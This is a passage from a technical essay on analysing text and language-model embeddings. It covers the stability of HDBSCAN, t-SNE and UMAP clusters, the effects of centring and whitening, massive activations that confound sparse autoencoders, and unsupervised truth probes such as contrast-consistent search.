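An outlying sentence with no close neighbours has long links, so it drops out early and becomes noise. But a sentence labelled as noise isn't necessarily outlying. Like other methods based on local density, HDBSCAN would probably flag the sentence about footballers' tax and miss the fifty copies of an advertisement. It would also label ten sentences on a rare subject as noise if the minimum cluster size were 50.

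Density-based clustering could assign distant sentences to ordinary topics, instead of marking them as noise, if it is run on a t-SNE map of the embeddings. This is because t-SNE gives every item neighbours, however distant, and tries to place the item near them. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on sentence embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles about five subjects. When they added 1,100 points far from the rest, the clusters on the map stayed intact.

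Just 220 points of another kind halved the map's silhouette score for the five subjects. In a simpler version of this test, a single such point lay at the centre of the data and became the nearest neighbour of most other points, like the hubs described earlier. A t-SNE map can therefore hide outlying sentences but change greatly because of a few central ones. A single central point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

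The number of noise sentences can also vary between similar runs. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied BERTopic to 270,929 Reddit documents, once for each requested number of topics from 10 to 15. Five runs gave identical results, with 6 clusters and 3,956 noise documents (1.5 per cent of the corpus). The run with 12 requested topics gave 12 clusters and 14,015 noise documents (5.2 per cent). The requested number probably didn't cause the change, because it takes effect only after HDBSCAN has finished. A document's noise label may depend on the run as well as on its content.

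### Stable clusters and correct clusters

*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) names UMAP and HDBSCAN as the sources of variation between BERTopic runs. But HDBSCAN has no random step, so if the embeddings and settings stay the same, the variation must come from UMAP. In one example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), a UMAP map of nerve fibres split one class by placing another between its parts, and a second map with the same settings did not. The split class was well connected in UMAP's neighbour graph, so the split arose when UMAP arranged the points.

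*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-modelling tools often reach an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs. At that level, many documents would change topics from one run to the next. An independent measurement would be more convincing, because the paper proposes a competing method.

Small changes in the data can also affect the map. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, resampled data sets, duplicated their outliers and added noise before making each map. t-SNE often scored well on the original data but was sensitive to some of these changes. With principal components, duplicating outliers equal to 10 per cent of a worm cell data set reduced continuity, the extent to which original neighbours remain neighbours on the map, from 0.87 to 0.76 for the most sensitive cells.

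*A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) recommends t-SNE for maps of text collections, especially because it preserved local structure best. This is consistent with the other results, since even the best available method can move some texts between groups.

Getting the same clusters in every run doesn't show that they are the right ones. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated 50 artificial corpora from ten known topics and fitted an older, word-count-based topic model to each corpus 50 times. The runs generally agreed with one another more than with the true topics. In the example with articles and bills, k-means would separate the two sources in every run if the analyst always kept the clustering with the lowest error.

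### Checks on a set of clusters

The first check is to compare the clusters with everything known about the texts, including source, language, date, author, text length and vector length. If a source supplies half the corpus but 95 per cent of a cluster, the cluster probably reflects the source. ARI is safer than NMI for this comparison because it corrects for chance. An analyst who prefers NMI can recalculate it with shuffled labels to see how much of the original value could be due to chance. Clustering each source separately also helps, because a topic that appears in only one source may be a feature of that source.

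Changing the random seed and the number of clusters shows which groups persist. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but analysts then can't see how much the groups vary between seeds. They can run the method perhaps twenty times and calculate the adjusted Rand index between every pair of runs. They can also record how often each pair of texts ends up in the same cluster, which identifies the texts that keep changing clusters. Groups that appear in only a few runs are weak evidence for a topic.

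If the clusters came from a map, the next step is to check them against the original embeddings. If texts on opposite sides of a gap are often among each other's ten nearest neighbours in the original space, the gap is probably an artefact of the map. The nearest neighbours of sentences labelled as noise show whether those sentences are isolated or belong to a group too small to count as a cluster. Running HDBSCAN on the original embeddings is a less reliable test, because when distances are nearly equal, dense regions are hard to tell from sparse ones and most texts may be labelled as noise.

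An analyst can test whether two clusters have a gap between them by finding their centres using half the texts and projecting the other half onto the line through those centres. Two separate peaks in the projected values suggest two groups, while a single broad peak suggests that clustering split a continuous range. Using different texts for the two steps matters because, in hundreds of dimensions, k-means can find a direction that separates almost any small sample.

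## What centring, whitening and length normalisation change

Analysts often transform embeddings before comparing or clustering them, so that a shared mean, a dominant direction or differences in vector length don't distort the results. Each transformation can change some results and not others. For example, subtracting the mean can change a sentence's nearest neighbour by cosine, but it can't change the k-means clusters.

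### Five common transformations

Let x be an embedding, c the centre and σᵢ the standard deviation of coordinate i. The principal components u₁, u₂, … have length one, and the variances along them are λ₁, λ₂, …, from largest to smallest. The activation along component i, measured from the centre, is aᵢ = uᵢ·(x − c).

| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| Centring | x − c |
| Scaling each coordinate to unit variance | (xᵢ − cᵢ)/σᵢ in every coordinate i |
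| Removing the top k components | (x − c) − a₁u₁ − … − aₖuₖ |
| Whitening | (a₁/√λ₁)u₁ + (a₂/√λ₂)u₂ + … |
| Length normalisation | x/‖x‖ |

Whitening divides the activation along each component by its standard deviation, so the variance becomes 1 in every direction. In matrix form, the result is W(x − c), with W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the components and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances. This version is called ZCA whitening. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) uses it because it moves the vectors less, in mean squared distance, than any other whitening.

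PCA whitening keeps aᵢ/√λᵢ as the new coordinates. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) combines it with shortening, which drops the components with the least variance. Without shortening, all exact forms of whitening differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they give the same distances, cosines and k-means groups. After whitening, the distance between two sentence embeddings x and y equals their Mahalanobis distance before whitening, √((x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y)), where Σ is the covariance matrix.

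### What stays the same

The table shows which results each transformation can change. An oblique direction combines several neurons. The k-means column assumes equivalent starting centres.

| Transformation | Euclidean neighbours | Cosine neighbours | K-means groups | Ranking along one neuron | Ranking along an oblique direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Same | Can change | Same | Same | Same |
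| Scaling coordinates | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Removing top components | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| ZCA whitening | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Length normalisation | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Centring subtracts the same vector c from every point. Since (x − c) − (y − c) = x − y, the distances between points do not change, and k-means finds the same groups with shifted centres. Centring also leaves every list of top activations unchanged.

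Cosine depends on angles at the origin, and centring moves the origin. In the bread example, the cosines of "How do I bake bread?" with the other sentences change as follows:

| Sentence | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Baking bread." | **1.00** | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| "How do I bake a cake?" | 0.96 | **0.99** | **1.41** |
| "What does 'bread' mean in this song?" | 0.60 | −0.88 | 8.06 |

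The nearest neighbour by cosine is now the cake question, which was already nearest by distance.

Scaling divides all of a neuron's activations by the same positive number, so the ranking of sentences by that neuron's activation stays the same. An oblique direction combines several coordinates, and scaling changes their relative weights, so the ranking along it can change. For example, along the direction that weights both coordinates equally, the song question ranks first before scaling but third afterwards, when "How do I bake bread?" ranks first.

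Scaling each coordinate to unit variance helps with an outlier dimension but not with a dominant direction that runs diagonally. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. The variance is then 1.98 along one diagonal and 0.02 along the other. Scaling changes nothing because both coordinates already have unit variance, but whitening would equalise the variance along the two diagonals.

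A simple identity shows what whitening does to top activations:

(Wx)·v = x·(Wᵀv)

Ranking sentences along a direction v after whitening gives the same order as ranking them along Wᵀv before it, where W is the whitening matrix. Whitening therefore changes a neuron's list of top sentences, but some direction in the original space already had the new list. Outlying sentences can still fill these lists, and some may become outliers only after whitening, because it stretches components with low variance. For example, a sentence 1 unit from the centre along a component with variance 0.01 is 10 units away after whitening.

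Length normalisation does not change the angles between vectors, but it can change how they rank by activation. In the equal-weight direction, the song question drops from first place to last. The order of the steps also matters, because normalising centred vectors generally shifts their mean away from zero, and centring normalised vectors means they no longer have length one.

### How whitening affects k-means

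In the corpus of articles and bills, the four groups lie at (±1.5, ±1), and k-means with two clusters separates the sources. Whitening moves the groups to (±1, ±1). Splitting by source and splitting by topic then both have an error of 1 per text, so the k-means objective does not favour either. Removing PC1 instead would delete the source and leave the topic. Whitening therefore only weakens a dominant confounder, whereas erasure with known labels removes it.

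Whitening also weakens a dominant topic. The two Gaussian groups from the discussion of silhouettes have equal numbers of texts and centres 10 apart in 768 dimensions. Splitting the corpus by group reduces the k-means error by 25 per text, while cutting the corpus in half along any other coordinate reduces it by only 2/π, or about 0.64. The variance along the line between the centres is 26, of which 25 is between the groups and 1 is within them. Whitening divides this variance by 26, so splitting by group then reduces the error by only 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a cut along another coordinate. The groups are still ten within-group standard deviations apart, but k-means can more easily settle on the wrong split.

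*Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026) shows a related effect in embeddings of people. Before whitening, more than half the people were in fewer than 5 per cent of the clusters. Afterwards, the clusters were nearly equal in size. Real communities differ in size, so equal sizes aren't evidence of better clusters. Whitening also changed many of the similarities, as the correlation between the cosines of random pairs before and after whitening was 0.70.

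### Can an even space have clear clusters?

The argument by Mickus and Attieh that isotropy and well-defined clusters are incompatible has four steps:

1. The silhouette score is highest when distances between groups are large and distances within groups are small.
2. IsoScore is highest when the variances along all the principal components are equal, which means that the list of variances has a cosine of 1 with a list of ones.
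3. Up to a constant factor, this cosine is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points. A perfectly even space must therefore maximise the distances within groups as well as between them.
4. No arrangement can make the distances within groups both as small and as large as possible, unless every point has its own group.

The third step fails. For variances V₁, …, V_d, the cosine is

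(V₁ + … + V_d) / √(d(V₁² + … + V_d²))

The sum of squared distances is proportional to the numerator, but the argument omits the denominator, a limitation that Mickus and Attieh acknowledge. Doubling every vector quadruples the sum of squared distances but leaves the cosine unchanged. Evenness depends on how the variance is divided among directions, not on its total.

A space with four tight clusters can therefore be perfectly even, as in the earlier counterexample, and whitening can produce such a space. If the texts within each of the four groups of articles and bills share a single embedding, whitening raises IsoScore from 0.74 to 1 and leaves the silhouette score at 1.

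The claim holds for tight clusters when there are no more clusters than dimensions, because k centres vary along at most k − 1 directions. It would take at least 769 tight clusters to fill 768 dimensions evenly, and most analysts look for far fewer topics than that.

This condition also explains why IsoScore fell as the silhouette score rose in Mickus and Attieh's experiments. They repeated their main test with three sentence embedding models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, and again found strong negative correlations between the two scores, from −0.84 to −0.94. The GLUE tasks have two or three labels each, while the embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so pulling the embeddings into two or three tight groups has to make the space less even.

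Groups can also be easy to separate without being tight. The two Gaussian groups have an IsoScore of 0.57 but a silhouette score of only 0.03, so whether they count as well defined depends on the measure.

### Evidence from text clustering

In a case study titled *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023), Ait-Saada and Nadif examined whether anisotropy harms text clustering. Mickus and Attieh cite it for the claim that high anisotropy yields high-quality representations for clustering, while Tsukagoshi and Sasano cite it for the weaker claim that greater isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering. The weaker claim is safer to rely on because it follows from the stronger one.

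*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) compared IsoScore with task results across different ways of pooling and transforming token vectors. IsoScore correlated above 0.54 with similarity-task scores in six of eight models, but reached a moderate correlation with clustering scores in only four. Even so, each model's best clustering score came from a version with a higher IsoScore than plain averaging produced. Some increase in evenness can therefore accompany better clusters, although the pooling changes may have helped for other reasons.

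### Graded similarity

Whitening most clearly helps when the task is to rank pairs by similarity and the original space is very uneven. Mickus and Attieh suggest that clusters hinder such rankings because cosine similarity jumps sharply from one cluster to another.

Ono and colleagues estimated the whitening matrix for each of seven models from up to 100,000 vocabulary items or sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then measured the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings for sentence pairs:

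| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.845 | 0.811 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.707 | 0.684 |

Whitening brought the mean cosine to 0.04 or less in every model, but only GPT-2 and GloVe improved on this test. GPT-2 still scored well below the untransformed SimCSE models, so whitening can't replace contrastive training. Results were better for single words, where GPT-2's correlation on one set of word pairs rose from 0.263 to 0.620, and BERT and RoBERTa also improved.

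Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening improved sentence similarity results for BERT and LLaMA, but not for models already trained to produce embeddings. Their BERT result may differ from that of Ono and colleagues because of the texts used to estimate the covariance. Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia and suggest that a mismatch with other text could explain the losses in the SimCSE models.

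Whitening can also reverse what an analyst concludes about a model. Ono and colleagues applied it to the Word Embedding Association Test, which uses cosine similarity to compare how closely two groups of words, such as musical instruments and weapons, are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. Of 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, weapons were closer than instruments to pleasant words until whitening reversed the order. The result after whitening is more plausible, but the tests of racial and gender associations have no known right answer for a given model, so an association that appears only before or only after whitening needs other evidence.

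A more targeted method related to centring subtracts something the analyst knows to be irrelevant. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *CASE*, studied how similar two sentences are with respect to a condition, such as the colour of a dress. They embedded the condition in the context of each sentence, then subtracted the embedding of the condition alone, so each condition had its own centre. They also tested variants that embedded the sentence instead of the condition, or joined the two texts. Across all variants, subtraction brought the cosines closer to human ratings in 10 of 12 comparisons. For one encoder, the rank correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.15.

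Isotropy also rose in all six encoders, but this doesn't show that greater isotropy caused the improvement. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2023) prove in *Metrics for quantifying isotropy in high dimensional unsupervised clustering tasks* that one common measure of isotropy falls when a set of points moves away from the origin. Rajaee and Pilehvar also used this measure, which is a ratio of exponential sums. Subtracting a shared vector can raise the score on such a measure without changing the shape of the point cloud, but it would not change IsoScore.

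### Losses in classification

Whitening is much riskier for classification. Forooghi and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of seven datasets from eight models, and whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 combinations. The average loss was 3 to 4 percentage points for models with 768 coordinates, 7 points for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 14 to 15 points for three models with 4,096. They tried five versions of whitening and reached the same conclusion with each.

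A linear classifier can in principle compensate for whitening by adjusting its weights, because whitening is reversible, but it learns from limited data, and whitening enlarges directions that may contain mostly noise. Whitening a small set of texts with its own covariance can also make them all equally distant from one another, whatever their content. This happens when n texts vary along n − 1 directions, as they normally do if their embeddings have at least n − 1 coordinates, because whitening makes the variances along those directions equal. Three texts, for example, become the corners of an equilateral triangle.

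This may explain some of the largest losses. LLaMA embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, and their accuracy fell by about 30 points on datasets of 3,777 and 5,956 samples, compared with 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,000. Accuracy fell by only 5 points on the smallest dataset, with 1,513 samples, but it had started at just 72 per cent. This explanation assumes that Forooghi and colleagues estimated the covariance separately for each dataset, as their algorithm suggests.

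### How much evenness to aim for

Full whitening isn't safe even with a large sample. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the mean and covariance from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested several corrections on five contrastively trained models. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over hundreds of tasks of different kinds. Every correction shown except centring alone ends with length normalisation.

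| Model | Length of the mean | Centring alone | Centring and normalising | Removing PC1 | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | −0.14 | +0.40 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that mild corrections help when the mean vector is long, but that full whitening removes useful structure. The gains are small and may not come from making the space more even. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so normalising centred embeddings leaves their cosines unchanged. The extra gain from normalisation must therefore come from tasks where length matters, such as training a classifier.

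For e5-large-instruct, whose mean vector has length 0.85, centring leaves vectors with a typical length of √(1 − 0.85²), or 0.53, and normalising them nearly doubles that. If the classifier penalises large weights, longer inputs let it fit the data more closely. This explanation would fit a broader test of 38 models, in which removing the mean direction and normalising helped classification more when the mean was longer (r = 0.72). Multiplying the centred vectors by a constant instead of normalising them would show how much of the improvement in classification comes from scale.

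In some recent embedding models, how evenly the embeddings spread across directions depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's IsoScores imply that gte-Qwen2 has about 20 effective dimensions with classification prompts and 280 to 290 with retrieval prompts. With classification prompts, it averaged 76.3 using only the first two of its 3,584 coordinates, slightly above E5-large's 75.7 with all 1,024. Retrieval has to distinguish texts on the same subject, which takes more directions than sorting them into a few classes. These are observations of trained models, so they don't show that making the space less even would improve classification.

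An analyst can also whiten partially, by dividing each component by √(λᵢ + ε) instead of √λᵢ. Components with variances well above ε end up with nearly equal variance, while those well below it stay small relative to the rest. The right ε depends on the scale of the embeddings. Ono and colleagues used 0.001, but in vectors of length one with 1,024 coordinates, the average variance can't exceed 1/1,024, so the same setting would leave the variances much less even. Ren and colleagues used 0.000001, which is close to full whitening. If some texts have topic labels, an analyst can cluster them without whitening and with several values of ε, then compare each result with the labels.

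## Language-model activations dominated by one direction

Researchers often study a language model's token vectors instead of pooling them into a sentence embedding. In the middle layers of many models, a single direction accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance of these vectors. A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors can then look far more accurate than it is, and the features that seem most important may not reappear when researchers retrain it. Methods that search activations for a concept without labels have a related weakness, because they tend to return whichever property varies most.

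### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors, often those of the first token in a text. Delisle and Tan explain in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that early feed-forward layers produce these values, which can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Later layers then attend strongly to the tokens that have them.

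A few such tokens are enough to dominate the variance. Suppose a fraction p of tokens have the value M in one coordinate and all other tokens have 0 there. The variance of that coordinate is p(1 − p)M², which is 22,275 if p is 0.01 and M is 1,500. If the other 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1, this coordinate accounts for 97 per cent of the total. PC1 then points along it, even though 99 per cent of the tokens have the same value there.

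GPT-2 is close to this case. In its middle layer, Delisle and Tan found 97 per cent of the variance on PC1, but only 4 per cent when they left out the first token of each text. Leaving it out lowered the share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96 to 92 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, and in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed above 99 per cent. The first token therefore can't be the only cause in Pythia and Qwen.

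The dominant direction develops during training, and its share of the variance changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 10 per cent of the variance after the first layer, 93 per cent after the fourth and 6 per cent after the final normalisation step. In versions of the model with random weights, it accounted for about 5 per cent throughout.

Language models predict worse without this direction, although it may contain little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's value along PC1 with a single average, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each token's position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. The results for GPT-2 were similar. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position average restored only part of the performance.

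### Important features that don't recur

Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on middle-layer activations from ten models, with two to five random seeds per model. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as the activations had coordinates. Each used the TopK design, keeping the 64 largest feature activations for each token and setting the rest to zero.

They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the language model's prediction loss rose. A feature counted as recurring if another run had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The results for nine of the models are:

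| Model | Variance on PC1 | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
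| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In the five most affected models (Qwen, GPT-2 and the three larger Pythias), on average only about 3 of the 50 most important features recurred in another run. About 27 of 50 features chosen at random would have recurred. Llama-3.1-70B, the tenth model, had a milder version of the problem, as 38 per cent of its top 50 features recurred, compared with 56 per cent of all features.

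The results for the two Gemma models are consistent with important features being the easiest to find again, while those for Pythia-70M show no difference. Layer depth also matters. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11 per cent of the variance, 96 per cent of the top 50 features recurred.

The problem is limited to the top of the ranking, but that is where researchers look when they choose features to study. Across all features, more important ones were slightly more likely to recur in every model.

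The recurrence of the top 50 features also depends on how importance is measured. With the same GPT-2 autoencoders, leaving the first token out of the loss raised recurrence from 5.5 to 70 per cent. Replacing a feature's nonzero activations with other values it normally takes, instead of with zero, gave a recurrence of 83 per cent in GPT-2 but 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

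Suppose the activation vector is a·v, where v is a direction of length one. An autoencoder can rebuild it with a single feature along v, or with two features that lean to opposite sides:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u  and  d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both features have activation a/(2 cos θ), their u components cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. This works for every angle θ below 90 degrees and every choice of u, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions.

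If θ = 60 degrees and a = 1,000, both features have an activation of 1,000. If a second run uses a direction u′ at right angles to u, its features have a cosine of 0.25 with those of the first run. Neither pair recurs by the 0.7 standard, although both runs reconstruct the vector perfectly.

The same example shows why such features seem important. Setting one of them to zero leaves 500v + 866u or 500v − 866u, so the activation loses half of its component along v and gains a large component along u. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lay outside PC1. In four of the affected models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature, which suggests that these features seem important mostly because removing them breaks the cancellation, rather than because a concept is lost.

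Features that partly align with PC1 made up about 1 per cent of all active features, but in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen they took up about 63 of the 64 available places on tokens with massive activations.

A penalty on the size of the activations should favour the single feature, since the pair needs a total activation of 2,000 to do what one aligned feature does with 1,000. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 made the features more similar across runs, raising the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still filled 73 per cent of the top 50 rather than being replaced by a single aligned feature.

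The older autoencoder design described at the start penalises activations instead of fixing their number. With that design, 95 to 100 per cent of the top 50 recurred in all eight models tested, so the recurrence rate depends on the choice of autoencoder.

### Why variance explained can mislead

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction by the share of variance it explains. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, E₁ the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and E₂ the unexplained fraction of everything else. Then

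E_total = w·E₁ + (1 − w)·E₂

Autoencoders rebuild a dominant PC1 almost perfectly, so E₁ is close to zero and

E₂ / E_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

This ratio is the factor by which the total score understates the error outside PC1. It is 2 when PC1 holds half the variance, 10 when it holds 90 per cent and 1,000 when it holds 99.9 per cent. Delisle and Tan measured it on nine models, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2 per cent:

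| Model | Total variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Qwen's autoencoder explains a larger share of the total variance than Gemma's, but a smaller share of the variance outside PC1. Reconstructing Qwen's activations from only their mean and PC1 would explain 99.9 per cent of the total variance, but none of the variance in other directions.

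A reconstruction from the 64 principal components after PC1 leaves 59 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the 33 per cent doesn't mean that the autoencoder is useless.

Several published autoencoders largely avoid the problem because their developers normalised the activations or left out special tokens. The median factor was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 when measured on all tokens. Qwen Scope's developers had removed tokens with extremely long vectors before training, and when Delisle and Tan did the same in their evaluation, the factor for early and middle layers fell to about 1.03. Comparing scores therefore requires knowing which tokens they cover.

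### Training with PC1 removed

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract each vector's PC1 component, train the autoencoder on the remainder, and add the component back to the output. The language model still receives the component, which it needs, but the autoencoder no longer has to reconstruct it.

In the models where important features had been less likely to recur than others, recurrence of the top 50 features rose to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. The error outside PC1 fell by 34 per cent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. Part of this gain comes from storing one extra number per token. When one fewer feature was used to offset this, nearly all of the improvement remained in Qwen, and 68 to 80 per cent remained in three other models.

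The change doesn't make autoencoders stable in general. The share of all features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. If the aim is only to choose important features from an existing autoencoder, leaving those that align with PC1 out of the ranking works about as well. This removed 0.7 to 4 per cent of the features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred.

Features chosen from the corrected rankings were also somewhat more useful. In one test, Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and changed their activations to make a model prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse, as if the subject of the sentence had changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the PC1-aligned features removed from the ranking, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 65 per cent of cases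 with either ranking.

Other benefits were less consistent. Descriptions of the top features predicted those features' activations better in the five most affected models but worse in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.

In Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for removing PC1. But whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, because small relative errors along PC1 become large when the whitening is undone.

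### Features that never activate

A large mean can also leave a sparse autoencoder with features that are inactive on every input, which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. These features waste capacity, and training can't easily improve them because inactive features receive no learning signal.

Let w be a feature's encoder vector at the start of training, when it is a random direction of length one, and let μ be the mean activation vector. The value that decides whether the feature is active is

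w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every input. Over random directions in d dimensions, it has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The other term varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. Among 100,000 inputs with Gaussian activations, the largest value of this term is about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. If w·μ lies further below zero than that, no input can activate the feature. With γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ and Φ(z) the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, the probability of this is

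Φ(−4.26/γ)

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature must also rank among the largest k of n values on at least one input. When γ is large, the same features win almost every time, and the probability of never winning is about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t is the value that a fraction k/n of Gaussian draws exceed. For 64 of 8,192 features, t is 2.42, and the formulas give:

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
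|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99% |

Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations with one dominant coordinate, where they could set γ directly. The share of inactive features rose steadily with γ and closely followed the formula for features that never exceed zero. The TopK formula fitted well for γ above 3. Across 454 combinations of real models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that never exceeded zero and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top k.

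Subtracting the mean before training removes the constant term. This reduced the share of features inactive at the start of training from 83 per cent to almost none in the protein model ESM3, and from 98 to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3, which predicts molecular structures. Without centring, training can eventually learn the mean, but when γ is high this is so slow that most features were still inactive after two million steps. Centring can't change a ranking along a fixed direction, but it can change which features are active, because a feature is active only above a fixed threshold.

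Inactive autoencoder features are mostly a problem outside language models, since Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without them on every language model they tried. Centring doesn't solve the problem with PC1, since Delisle and Tan had already subtracted the mean. Centring removes the shift in the mean caused by a coordinate that is large for every token, but not the variance added by one that is large for only a few tokens.

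### Probes that look for truth without labels

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but some have tried to train them without labels, partly because people may not know the right answers to the questions they want to ask a model.

These methods start from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so the analyst subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, does the same for "No", and usually divides by the standard deviations. The analyst hopes the largest remaining difference is between true and false. One method takes PC1 of the differences between paired vectors and classifies questions by the sign of their activation along it.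 Another runs k-means with two clusters.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead trains a probe p that gives each text a probability of being true. For a pair x⁺ and x⁻, it minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything.

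Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth rather than something else, though the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can detect every such property or that training will find it.

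"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports experiments suggesting that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. The researchers asked Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and k-means then separated the activations by the added word and did no better than chance at separating positive from negative reviews. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, also identified the word perfectly. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain information about whether a review was positive or negative.

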